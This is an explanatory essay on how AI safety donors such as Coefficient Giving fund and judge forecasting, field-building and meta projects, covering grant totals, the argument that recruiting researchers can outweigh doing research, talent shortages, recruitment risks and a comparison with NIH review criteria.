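# How funders evaluate forecasting, field-building and other non-technical work in AI safety

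## What forecasting, field-building and meta projects are, and who pays for them

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its donors pay for technical research, which produces methods, experiments, proofs or tools that bear directly on making AI systems safe. They also pay for much work that yields no technical result, including forecasts of AI progress, courses and fellowships for newcomers, conferences, shared offices, and schemes that pass money on to smaller projects. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The guide attributes much of that growth to deliberate recruiting and training, but acknowledges that the arrival of large language models also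 drew people in.

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

### What the money buys

Technical research needs researchers and computing power. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory whose work includes AI control, the study of ways to keep a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and competitive salaries.

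Forecasting means estimating the odds of future events and later checking the estimates against what happened. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up a panel of AI experts. The institute launched such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute surveys the panel every month. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also polls 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert answered 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024. The funder gets a series of dated estimates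 with reasons, which anyone can score once the date has passed. Other forecasting grants pay for software platforms, research on methods, and tournaments.

Field-building is work that brings more people into a field, improves their skills or connects them with each other. Some funders, including Coefficient, call it capacity-building. It often takes the form of a talent programme, which is a course, fellowship or mentorship scheme meant to move people into the field. One prominent example is MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget alone come to roughly $30,000 per fellow. Fellows also get a mentor from a laboratory such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. According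 to MATS, fellows in an earlier cohort shared an office, attended seminars two or three times a week, wrote a research plan and presented a poster at a closing symposium.

A meta project helps other projects. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, provides working space to AI safety organisations and individuals. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, advises several donors at once on which applications to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's donors, reports that Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of the grants, with 3% for the platform and 2% for the part-time evaluators, and offers lower rates to donors who move large sums. At the full rate, the fee on a first round of about $45 million would be about $2.25 million.

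### How labels change the totals

These classes overlap, and funders define them differently. 80,000 Hours counts shared offices and grantmaking as field-building. Constellation provides office space and runs fellowships. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised more than $30 million in 2025 for research and field-building together. Outsiders therefore can't assign the whole sum to either category.

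Under Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, an open call for proposals, an academic laboratory could win money for a mentorship scheme but probably not for its general research. Coefficient acknowledges in the call that "the line can be fuzzy", and its own records show this. It listed the $3,382,029 grant to MATS described in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) under capacity-building. It also listed a later $2,321,550 grant there, although that money paid for the research projects of one MATS cohort.

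Forecasting grants are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records $10,080,000 over three years under forecasting, but the funder listed its support for the institute's expert panel under risks from advanced AI. It did the same with the $100,000 grant described in *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*, which funded a test of how well language models forecast and came from a call for benchmarks of AI agents. A total of the grants labeled as forecasting would miss both. More money is involved with Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress through benchmarks and public data and for which Coefficient's grantmakers recommended a $68 million renewal in 2026. Epoch AI is hard to classify because measuring how fast AI improves is a form of research, but its use is close to that of forecasting.

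The way grants are classified can greatly change how much a funder appears to spend on direct safety work. In late 2024, a reader of Open Philanthropy's grants database sorted that year's technical AI safety grants by hand, mostly by title. The grants totaled $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The reader classed these tests as "investment", along with forecasting and talent development, and reserved "direct" for work such as interpretability, robustness and control. By that classification, very little of the technical budget went directly to making systems safe. With evaluations left out, technical spending had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

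A member of Open Philanthropy's staff objected that evaluation results can persuade people to put safeguards in place, and that the $28 million total excluded grants the funder had approved but not yet published. The first objection affects the totals more, because counting evaluations as "direct" would reduce the "investment" share from at least 68% to at most 32%. Another reader pointed out that the count was also biased in the opposite direction because it excluded Open Philanthropy's separate capacity-building budget, which funded much technical field-building, including the MATS grant.

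### Who pays, and how much

Estimates of the field's total budget have these problems too, as well as others that arise because many donors publish plans or partial lists instead of accounts. The table gives the figures Manifund had compiled by 1 November 2026 and the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own statement |
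| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; the foundation reported $130M+ in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The funder's stated ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement; over $60M mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Reported for the main round; subject to revision |
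| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | The organisers' expectation; no results published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Mixed |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because one funder's grant can become another's budget. They also omit most company and government support, such as NVIDIA's pledge in October 2026 to provide British research with computing time valued at $250 million over five years.

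Coefficient's row is worth checking because it is larger than all the others combined. Manifund reached $409 million by adding every published 2025 grant from two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and being on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figures differ because they cover different things. Manifund's may include grants unrelated to AI, while Coefficient does not mention policy work in describing its own. The public list of grants is also incomplete. Manifund could not find in it the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Using $351 million instead of $409 million reduces the field's 2025 total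 to about $508 million. Coefficient's share is around 70% on either count, so its views on what is worth funding strongly influence which projects exist. The OpenAI Foundation's row is much less certain. If the foundation gives only the $130 million it has mentioned this year, the 2026 total drops by $120 million.

The best single figure for non-technical funding comes from Asya Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient's capacity-building team. She reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, who make up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity. Its biggest grantees include MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. If all of the $150 million is part of the $351 million, field-building received about 43% of the total. That share is probably a little high, because the team works on catastrophic risk in general and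 only "mostly" on AI.

Individual grants have grown as well. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs a remote mentorship programme, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. It had begun the year with three employees. Most of the field's training places are still for researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation expect about 2,000 research fellows and only around 300 other fellows to go through programmes in 2026.

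Coefficient's leaders say their main constraint is staff time rather than money. According to a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Grantmakers who each handle that much money have few hours to examine any one project.

### The life of a grant

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. It closed its open call for AI governance proposals early in 2026 because, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it wanted staff to have more time to look for gaps in the field. The call for capacity-building work stayed open, so a group that wants to start a fellowship for security engineers, for example, can apply at any time. The form asks about the applicants, their organisation and the activities they want funded. Coefficient expects to decide on most applications within three months.

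Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. In the first, a grantmaker who likes an idea writes a short case for senior colleagues, who decide whether to look further. Applicants from an open call may skip this stage. In the second, the grantmaker investigates what the group will do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the plan would change with more or less money. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. In the third, senior staff read a fuller case and decide whether to approve the grant, often within two weeks. The fourth is mostly legal: a partner organisation that holds the money checks the recipient and pays. More than 99.5% of grants that pass the third stage go through, and in 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

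The fifth stage is follow-up. Coefficient Giving doesn't require a formal written report by default, although the law sometimes does. The grantmaker usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. As a grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates grantees eligible for renewal again, giving more weight to progress since the last grant. It tells its farm-animal grantees that if it decides not to renew, it often gives one more year of funding at the same level, but doesn't guarantee it.

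The funder has since shortened parts of this process. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the funder had approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Other funders decide on small grants even faster. BlueDot, for example, offers grants of up to $20,000 through a 15-minute application and replies in five days on average.

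### What a grantmaker needs to know at renewal

Without a formal report, the person deciding whether to renew a grant depends largely on what the grantee has tracked and what those records can show. BlueDot's courses are an example. Their theory of change, the stated steps from a project's activities to the result the funder wants, is roughly that people take a course on AI safety, some of them decide to work on the problem and find jobs, and their work lowers the risk from AI. Each step can fail separately. A popular course may lead to no career changes, and new recruits may do work of little use.

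An output is what a project produces, and an outcome is what changes in the world as a result. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, which is an output. Nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs, which is an outcome to the extent that the courses caused it. Some of those people would surely have entered the field without BlueDot. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, and nobody can observe the latter.

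80,000 Hours deals with this by supposing that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. If a course multiplies someone's chance of joining by 1.1, then 10 of every 11 people who join after taking it would have joined anyway, which leaves about 90 of the 1,000 careers to credit to the course. With the same data on jobs, the credit would be 500 careers if the course had doubled people's chances, and about 10 if it had raised them by 1%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which 80,000 Hours offers as an illustration rather than a measurement. The organisation also has a stake in the answer, since it does field-building itself and takes money from the same capacity-building team. Its wider argument, that an hour of recruiting can yield many hours of research,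 also depends on how much recruiting raises people's chances of joining.

Averages can also mislead because a few recruits may matter far more than the rest. Some donors therefore practise hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. BlueDot's seed grants for new organisations go up to $200,000. Ten at the maximum cost $2 million, and if nine achieve nothing, the tenth must be worth more than $2 million for the batch to have been a good use of money. EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, openly takes this approach with its new Transformative AI Fund, whose money it describes as early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure". A donor with that policy learns little from one failed grant, and may have to wait years before the results of the whole batch show whether it chose well.

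## The argument that recruiting researchers can beat doing research

Donors who favor funding courses and fellowships over further research usually rely on the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving describes a researcher who can spend a small amount of time either doing research or persuading an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of the friend's life. If the friend agrees, the researcher almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal calls this the naive version of the argument. It depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easily people of similar talent change their plans.

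### The argument as a formula

A short formula makes those conditions explicit:

Net value = N × Δp × V − C

N is the number of people a programme reaches, and Δp is the average change in each person's probability of entering the field. V is the value of the work an entrant goes on to do. C is the value of the work the organisers would have done otherwise. V and C are both in years of work by an average researcher.

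In Bergal's example, N is 1. If a career lasts 40 years and persuading the friend takes six months, V is 40 and C is 0.5. Recruiting then beats doing research if it raises the friend's chance of joining by more than 1.25 percentage points. This threshold is low mainly because the career is long, and some people in AI safety expect AI systems to take over research soon. If that leaves the friend only three useful years, the threshold rises to about 17 points.

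Programmes reach many people but give each one less attention. Suppose five average researchers give up a year to run a course for 200 people. Suppose also that each entrant then works for five years at half the average researcher's productivity, so V is 2.5. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented.

| Assumption changed | Δp | V | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
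| Starting case | 5 points | 2.5 | 5 | +20 |
| The course changes fewer minds | 1 point | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Entrants find little useful work | 5 points | 0.4 | 5 | −1 |
| Organisers were exceptional researchers | 5 points | 2.5 | 30 | −5 |
| All three are somewhat worse | 2 points | 1 | 10 | −6 |

One assumption has to be badly wrong before the sign flips, but moderate optimism about all three is enough to flip it as well.

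For BlueDot Impact, N × Δp is the 90 or so careers worked out earlier, if its courses made each person 10% more likely to join the field. 80,000 Hours notes that BlueDot has only seven staff and concludes that each has probably contributed more than they would have in direct work. Seven people working since 2021 would have given up roughly 35 years of other work. Recruiting was therefore the better use of their time if each extra career yields more than about five months of work as good as theirs would have been. If the effect were only 1%, there would be about 10 extra careers, and each would have to yield about three and a half years of such work.

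The formula omits the research time that mentors lose when they supervise fellows, and the work that recruits give up. One reader of Bergal's essay asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should switch to AI safety. Another replied that the field needs many kinds of skill, and mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. A donor who also cares about public health should still subtract what those doctors would have achieved there. The formula also leaves out money, so a funder has to compare the net value of a course with what the same grant would buy in research.

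### Whether careers can be influenced

Bergal argues that simple programmes reliably change what people work on. She cites her team's surveys of what people in the field remember influencing them, and personal accounts she collected for the essay. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on AI safety internships instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

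Other accounts in the same collection describe a smaller effect. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, believes he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Catherine Brewer, another Coefficient grantmaker, estimates that meeting people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety got her interested perhaps six months sooner. For someone who would have joined regardless, Δp is zero and the programme contributes only the extra months. Six months is a tenth of the five working years assumed in the table.

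Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked these accounts. They come from people who stayed in the field and did well, so they don't show how often the same retreat or reading group had no effect. But they make it hard to argue that career choices are too random to influence. The average size of that influence, which is an input to the formula, is still unknown.

### What the organisers give up

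Bergal thinks many of the people whom larger organisations, such as Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams, would hire next for technical or policy work could found or help start a capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact by doing so. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave Bergal a more cautious answer. He did not know how many such people had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. He said MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, training people and doing the research directly, and found it very unclear which was better. But he thought that, in hindsight, it would have been wrong to advise someone against working on MATS early on.

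Organisers do not need to be as good at research as their recruits. A mediocre researcher who is an excellent organiser gives up little by organising, so C is small and the argument is stronger. Bergal looks for entrepreneurship, social skill, operational competence and clear communication, which research jobs do not always reward. The choice is harder for people who excel at both research and organising.

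Researchers can also recruit people while doing direct work. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic may train dozens of students while spending most of their time on research. Those students should be counted in C, because the academic would stop training them after leaving to run a fellowship. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, supports more capacity-building but wants working researchers to do more of it alongside their research. Less research would then be lost for each person recruited.

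In 2021 Bergal spent half her time on technical safety grants and half on capacity-building grants. She judged the capacity-building team to be "several times (maybe an order of magnitude)" more impactful, which was one of her reasons for moving to it full time. She now says opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better than they did then, but she still considers capacity-building "massively underrated".

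Her judgement draws on experience of both jobs, but it is an impression, and she now works for the team it favours. The conclusion also depends on where in her range the true figure lies. If technical grants have become three times as good since 2021, a tenfold advantage for capacity-building then would be about threefold now, and a threefold advantage would be gone. Better technical projects also give recruits more useful things to do, which would restore some of capacity-building's advantage.

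### Which people are scarce

An extra recruit is worth much less if nobody can employ or supervise them. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring in AI safety. She reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. By comparison, 80,000 Hours counted just over a thousand people working full time in the whole field in 2025. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the 2026 graduates did so at the same rate, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 new places in a single year.

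MATS Research found signs of the same problem when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, most of them concerned with technical work. A major constraint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls, so organisations hire people who can work almost alone from the start. Some larger employers had spare supervision but could not get approval for new posts. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

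Suppose that 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors. The 301st junior adds little, because they either go unsupervised or take a place from someone almost as good. One more senior researcher adds their own work and places for three more juniors. A programme for experienced people could therefore do more good than a student programme, even if it reached far fewer people.

Żurek finds other shortages outside junior research, though the evidence for them varies.

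| Role | What seems to be scarce | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers | Interviews with employers |
| Information security | Specialists; very few programmes train them | A 2023 survey and job listings |
| Policy | People with both technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators | Unpublished data; little public information |
| Operations and field-building | Senior managers, and staff who know the field well | Interviews, posts and unpublished data |
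| Grantmaking | Almost everyone; only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide | Posts by grantmakers |
| Leaders and founders | Possibly leaders; no solid evidence on founders | Anecdotes |

She concludes that new training programmes would still be valuable if they brought in more senior people or filled the remaining gaps. She had worked in the field for only four months when she wrote the review, and she warns that most of it draws on a few sources, mainly MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers. Those organisations know the most about hiring, but they also run or fund the programmes in question.

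Readers disputed one of Żurek's explanations for the shortage, that there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When one reader doubted this, Żurek explained that such people exist but are hard to find as a group. Another reader replied that tens of thousands of people do this kind of work in the environmental, labour and social justice movements, and that the Sierra Club alone has about four million members. If that reader is right, the shortage is partly due to where AI safety organisations look for candidates.

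A February 2026 survey of field leaders adds some evidence. The organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. Advocacy and policy came top. Separately from the poll, the organisers read memos that attendees had written and reported broad agreement that the field's main constraint was talent, not funding. One respondent wanted recruitment to focus on experienced people who could lead organisations, and said that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. Critics noted that the summit had invited people who largely shared one outlook, which may partly explain the agreement.

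A field can have many applicants and still be short of good candidates. 80,000 Hours reports that some jobs attract hundreds of applications, but only a small fraction meet the employer's needs, and those few candidates tend to get several offers. The best candidate may be much better than the second best. A programme that brings in one excellent person can then be worth more than one that brings in fifty competent people, and ranking them by number of graduates would put the less valuable programme first.

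The shortage may also change. One reader of Bergal's essay expected a wave of new donors from Anthropic, after which people and projects worth funding would be scarcer than money. The reader argued that programmes should start before the money arrives, because training takes time. Another reader expected that about half of those who began studying AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Bergal replied to a similar worry that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most programmes are worthwhile even if AI advances very quickly. She made an exception for work with much younger people, such as high-school students. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgement and strategy to rise. If so, V will fall fastest for junior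 technical recruits, whom current fellowships produce in the largest numbers.

### How recruitment can do harm

Weak work can put off strong researchers. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants in this field, argued that low-quality work dilutes a field and attracts more of the same. A critic replied that experts are poor judges of new ideas, citing a list of 34 cases in which peer reviewers had rejected Nobel Prize-winning work. The critic added that a strict funder might filter out the most original people. The manager answered that talented newcomers look at what a young field has produced and leave if it seems amateurish. As an extreme example, the manager gave cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, which never won much scientific respect or money. Technical fellowships now accept under 3% of applicants, so they seem more likely to lose good people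 than to admit too many weak ones. Żurek suspects that overworked reviewers already reject promising applicants for fairly random reasons. Dilution could still occur after the fellowships end, if hundreds of fellows begin projects that nobody has time to supervise.

Recruiters may also misrepresent the field's ideas, alienate possible allies or give influence to people who misuse it. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once a major donor, among the wider movement's substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, but she doesn't show the calculation. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who stay away are hard to survey, so the belief has little evidence behind it.

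#### Recruiting recruiters

The multiplier argument implies that recruiting ten recruiters is better than recruiting ten researchers. If everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do research, yet a chain of recruiters is valuable only because of the researchers at the end of it. Errors also multiply along the chain, so if each of three recruiters overestimates their effect by a factor of two, the estimate for the whole chain is eight times too high.

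Hazell told Bergal that he would move a decent number of people from research and policy into capacity-building if he could. But training still leans heavily towards research. 80,000 Hours reports that even in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which Kairos runs for organisers of university groups, most participants have gone on to pursue research.

#### Graduates who speed up AI

A more serious worry is that safety programmes train people who then help to make AI more powerful (known as capabilities work). In a survey of MATS alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. A later comment on Bergal's essay, apparently by a MATS staff member, used longer-term career data and gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

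Defenders reply that safety is much the smaller field, so each new researcher there matters more. One gave the example of a programme that sends 500 graduates into each field when there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, which would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This helps if the ratio matters most, but if the danger depends on how soon powerful systems arrive, the 500 extra capabilities researchers do harm whatever happens to the ratio.

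The MATS commenter thought that one typical safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 typical capabilities researchers, and considered ten a reasonable figure too. On either figure, an 8:1 split is strongly positive. It would be net negative only if the average capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit did good. Another commenter questioned the categories, because some alignment work makes current models more useful without solving the problems of much stronger ones. If so, some of the eight should be counted as capabilities researchers.

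A few extreme cases could outweigh all these placements. One critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of early efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity-building has been strongly harmful so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies as results of recruiting must also count the whole movement that now works on catastrophic risk. She doubts that slower AI progress would have allowed much useful preparation, and she expects future recruitment to speed up AI far less now that so many others are investing in AI.

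A commenter she names as Habryka made a similar point about the benefits, but still found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative. He would judge programmes by where they send people. He disapproves of those that place graduates where the incentives favour building stronger AI, and approves of those that help others understand the situation accurately. A funder could apply this test before making a grant, whereas settling the dispute over the three companies would require knowing what would have happened otherwise.

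#### The founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress with Coefficient's support, is a recent case. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch in 2022, started the company Mechanize in April 2025 with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. According to Fortune, Barnett had already left Epoch by then. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents, with the aim of automating all work. They put the world's annual wages at about $60 trillion and predicted vast abundance. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

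Some critics went further and wrote that the founders had in effect used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. The documented link is less direct. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, where the founders had worked, while Mechanize's announcement lists private investors, including Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The founders could bring to Mechanize their experience in measuring AI systems, which is also useful for training such systems.

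*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, a start-up of about 35 people. The following month, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers had joined Google DeepMind, where they were expected to help its models catch up at programming. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

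For a funder that wants AI to advance more slowly, these careers have a negative V. Its size depends on how much sooner Google's models improve than they would have with other engineers, and on whether the founders would have started a similar company without working at Epoch. The founders would count the same careers as a benefit. Despite the departures, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended Epoch's $68 million renewal the following year.

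## How proposals are judged: technical and non-technical criteria compared

A grantmaker who accepts the multiplier argument still has to choose between particular courses and fellowships, usually before any of them has results. Reviewers can examine the planned method in a research proposal. A fellowship has a schedule and a budget but nothing comparable to a control group or a proof, so funders have to use other criteria. They also tend to publish less about these criteria than about those for research.

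### Two calls from the same funder

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Staff starred the topics they most wanted to fund and acknowledged that the list leaned towards topics they already knew.

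A companion guide, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out conditions for proposals in most areas, as well as qualities that would strengthen them. One area covers finding the variables, or "features", that a language model uses internally to represent things such as a topic or a date. Researchers often look for them with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Applicants had to name the weakness of such methods that they meant to tackle. Coefficient preferred substantially new techniques to small changes that raise a score on an established measure, and it wanted new techniques compared with existing ones on a standard benchmark where a suitable one existed. Another area covers toy models, which are small networks simplified for study. Applicants who wanted to use one to explain a puzzling behaviour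 of language models had to state the behaviour and give clear reasons why it mattered.

The capacity-building call mostly describes which projects are eligible. Coefficient Giving wants projects that bring new people into work on AI risk, support those already there, or contribute to public discussion of advanced AI. It gives many examples, such as a retreat for law students and a two-week course in interpretability. It prefers some kinds of events, including those that reach a new audience or create a meeting point where none existed. But the call sets no conditions on quality, so an applicant can't tell what would make one retreat for law students better than another. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*, a sister call from Coefficient Giving, sets none either.

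The two calls differ in format as well as subject, since one had a deadline and the other stays open. A fairer comparison comes from the AI governance call that closed in January 2026, in which Coefficient Giving set out what it wanted from research and from training side by side. It listed five features of a good research project:

- an open question relevant to catastrophic risk
- a realistic and clearly stated scope
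- a leader with a record of high-quality research
- a home at, or close collaboration with, an established institution
- results that could matter for strategy or policy

Coefficient expected successful research projects to have many of these features. For training programmes, it expected successful proposals to have at least one of two features: a solid record of relevant work, or a compelling case that the project would reduce catastrophic risk. On that wording, experienced organisers could qualify without a compelling case for the new programme.

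Coefficient assessed every proposal in the governance call on six broader considerations: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. The first stage of review concentrated on the first three. Coefficient said it judged applications "holistically", and it published no weights or pass marks. For a first grant, it usually preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider more after seeing evidence of success. A small first grant partly makes up for loose criteria, because the funder can see how a programme runs before committing much money.

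Funders can also judge meta projects by how much money they could raise from others. In a call for new global health funds, Coefficient Giving weighs both the direct use of its money and the fund's potential to attract and spend more than $100 million from other donors.

### How public science handles the same difference

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, publishes detailed criteria for both research and training grants. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* covers most research project grant applications due since January 2025. NIH (2025) gives reviewers a separate list of questions for institutional training grants, which pay universities to train groups of young researchers.

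| | Research project grants | Institutional training grants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score reflects | Likelihood of a sustained, powerful influence on the field | Likelihood that trainees will move into successful research careers |
| Separate scores for | Importance; rigour and feasibility | The programme; its directors; the mentors; the trainees; the training record |
| Judgement of the people | Sufficient or not, without a score | Scores for the directors and for the mentors |
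| Use of past results | Preliminary data; progress, if the grant is a renewal | Completion rates, research output and later careers of recent trainees |

In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) reduces the research criteria to three questions: "Should it be done?", "Can it be done well?" and whether the expertise and resources are in place. To answer the second, reviewers check the controls, the sample size and the plan for analysing the data. For the third, they no longer score researchers and their institutions but judge whether they are sufficient for the work. NIH made this change to limit the influence of general reputation.

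NIH can't easily do this for training, because good mentors are a large part of what the grant buys. Reviewers therefore ask whether there are enough mentors with the right expertise, whether the directors will give the programme enough time, and whether mentors and directors will learn to mentor well. They also ask how the programme differs from other externally funded programmes at the same university. Coefficient's capacity-building call has no such question, although AI safety fellowships recruit from overlapping groups of people.

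The training record is the most concrete of the five criteria. Reviewers look at how many trainees finished, what research they did and where they then worked. A new programme can instead submit the results of recent graduates from similar training. None of the questions covers what the trainees would have achieved without the programme, so a university that admits outstanding students can score well even if it teaches them little. NIH comes closer to assessing counterfactual impact when it asks whether recruiters will find candidates who could "strongly benefit" from the training.

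NIH has been giving more weight to outcomes in training applications. Its new data tables focus on what happens to trainees and collect the same information from every programme (NIH, 2026). NIH also groups applications of the same type within a review meeting, so reviewers can compare training programmes with each other rather than with laboratory experiments.

The European programme COST funds networks of researchers but not their research. Its reviewers therefore have to judge whether the researchers would gain from working together, and can't rely on the quality of an experiment.

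### One experiment and one fellowship

Two invented proposals show how the criteria work. In the first, two researchers ask for $400,000 to look for features that sparse autoencoders miss. They suspect that a language model represents the months of the year as a circle, which a method designed to find straight lines could miss. They plan to train a small program, called a probe, to predict the month from the model's internal activity.

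The proposal meets Coefficient's condition for this area because it names a specific weakness of existing methods. A reviewer would then ask whether the probe could find a circle that isn't there. In the guide, Coefficient suggests training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on the shuffled ones, it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and the result shows little about the model. If it scores only 10% on the shuffled labels, the evidence is much stronger. The reviewer can ask for this test before the grant is paid, even without knowing the applicants. A careful search that finds no circle would also be useful to other researchers.

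In the other proposal, three organisers ask for $600,000 to run a 12-week fellowship for 20 experienced security engineers who want to protect AI models from theft. Coefficient's capacity-building call lists information security as a relatively neglected subject for training, so the project is eligible. The grantmaker then has to judge its quality, mostly from evidence about people and circumstances.

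A grantmaker can judge organisers by their record. If they have run one weekend workshop for 30 engineers, the grantmaker can ask how many now work on AI security and whether anyone dropped out or complained. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), an 80,000 Hours career guide by a former Coefficient employee, adds the question of how much supervision a team needs, since close supervision takes time the grantmaker could spend on other grants.

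Applicants may present their results in the best light, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts. What they hear can be hard to weigh. In an example that 80,000 Hours blended from real cases, an applicant's last project collapsed because the applicant screamed at their staff. The applicant has since had anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. Grantmakers have to judge how much the old behaviour should count, because they can't settle that with a score for past performance.

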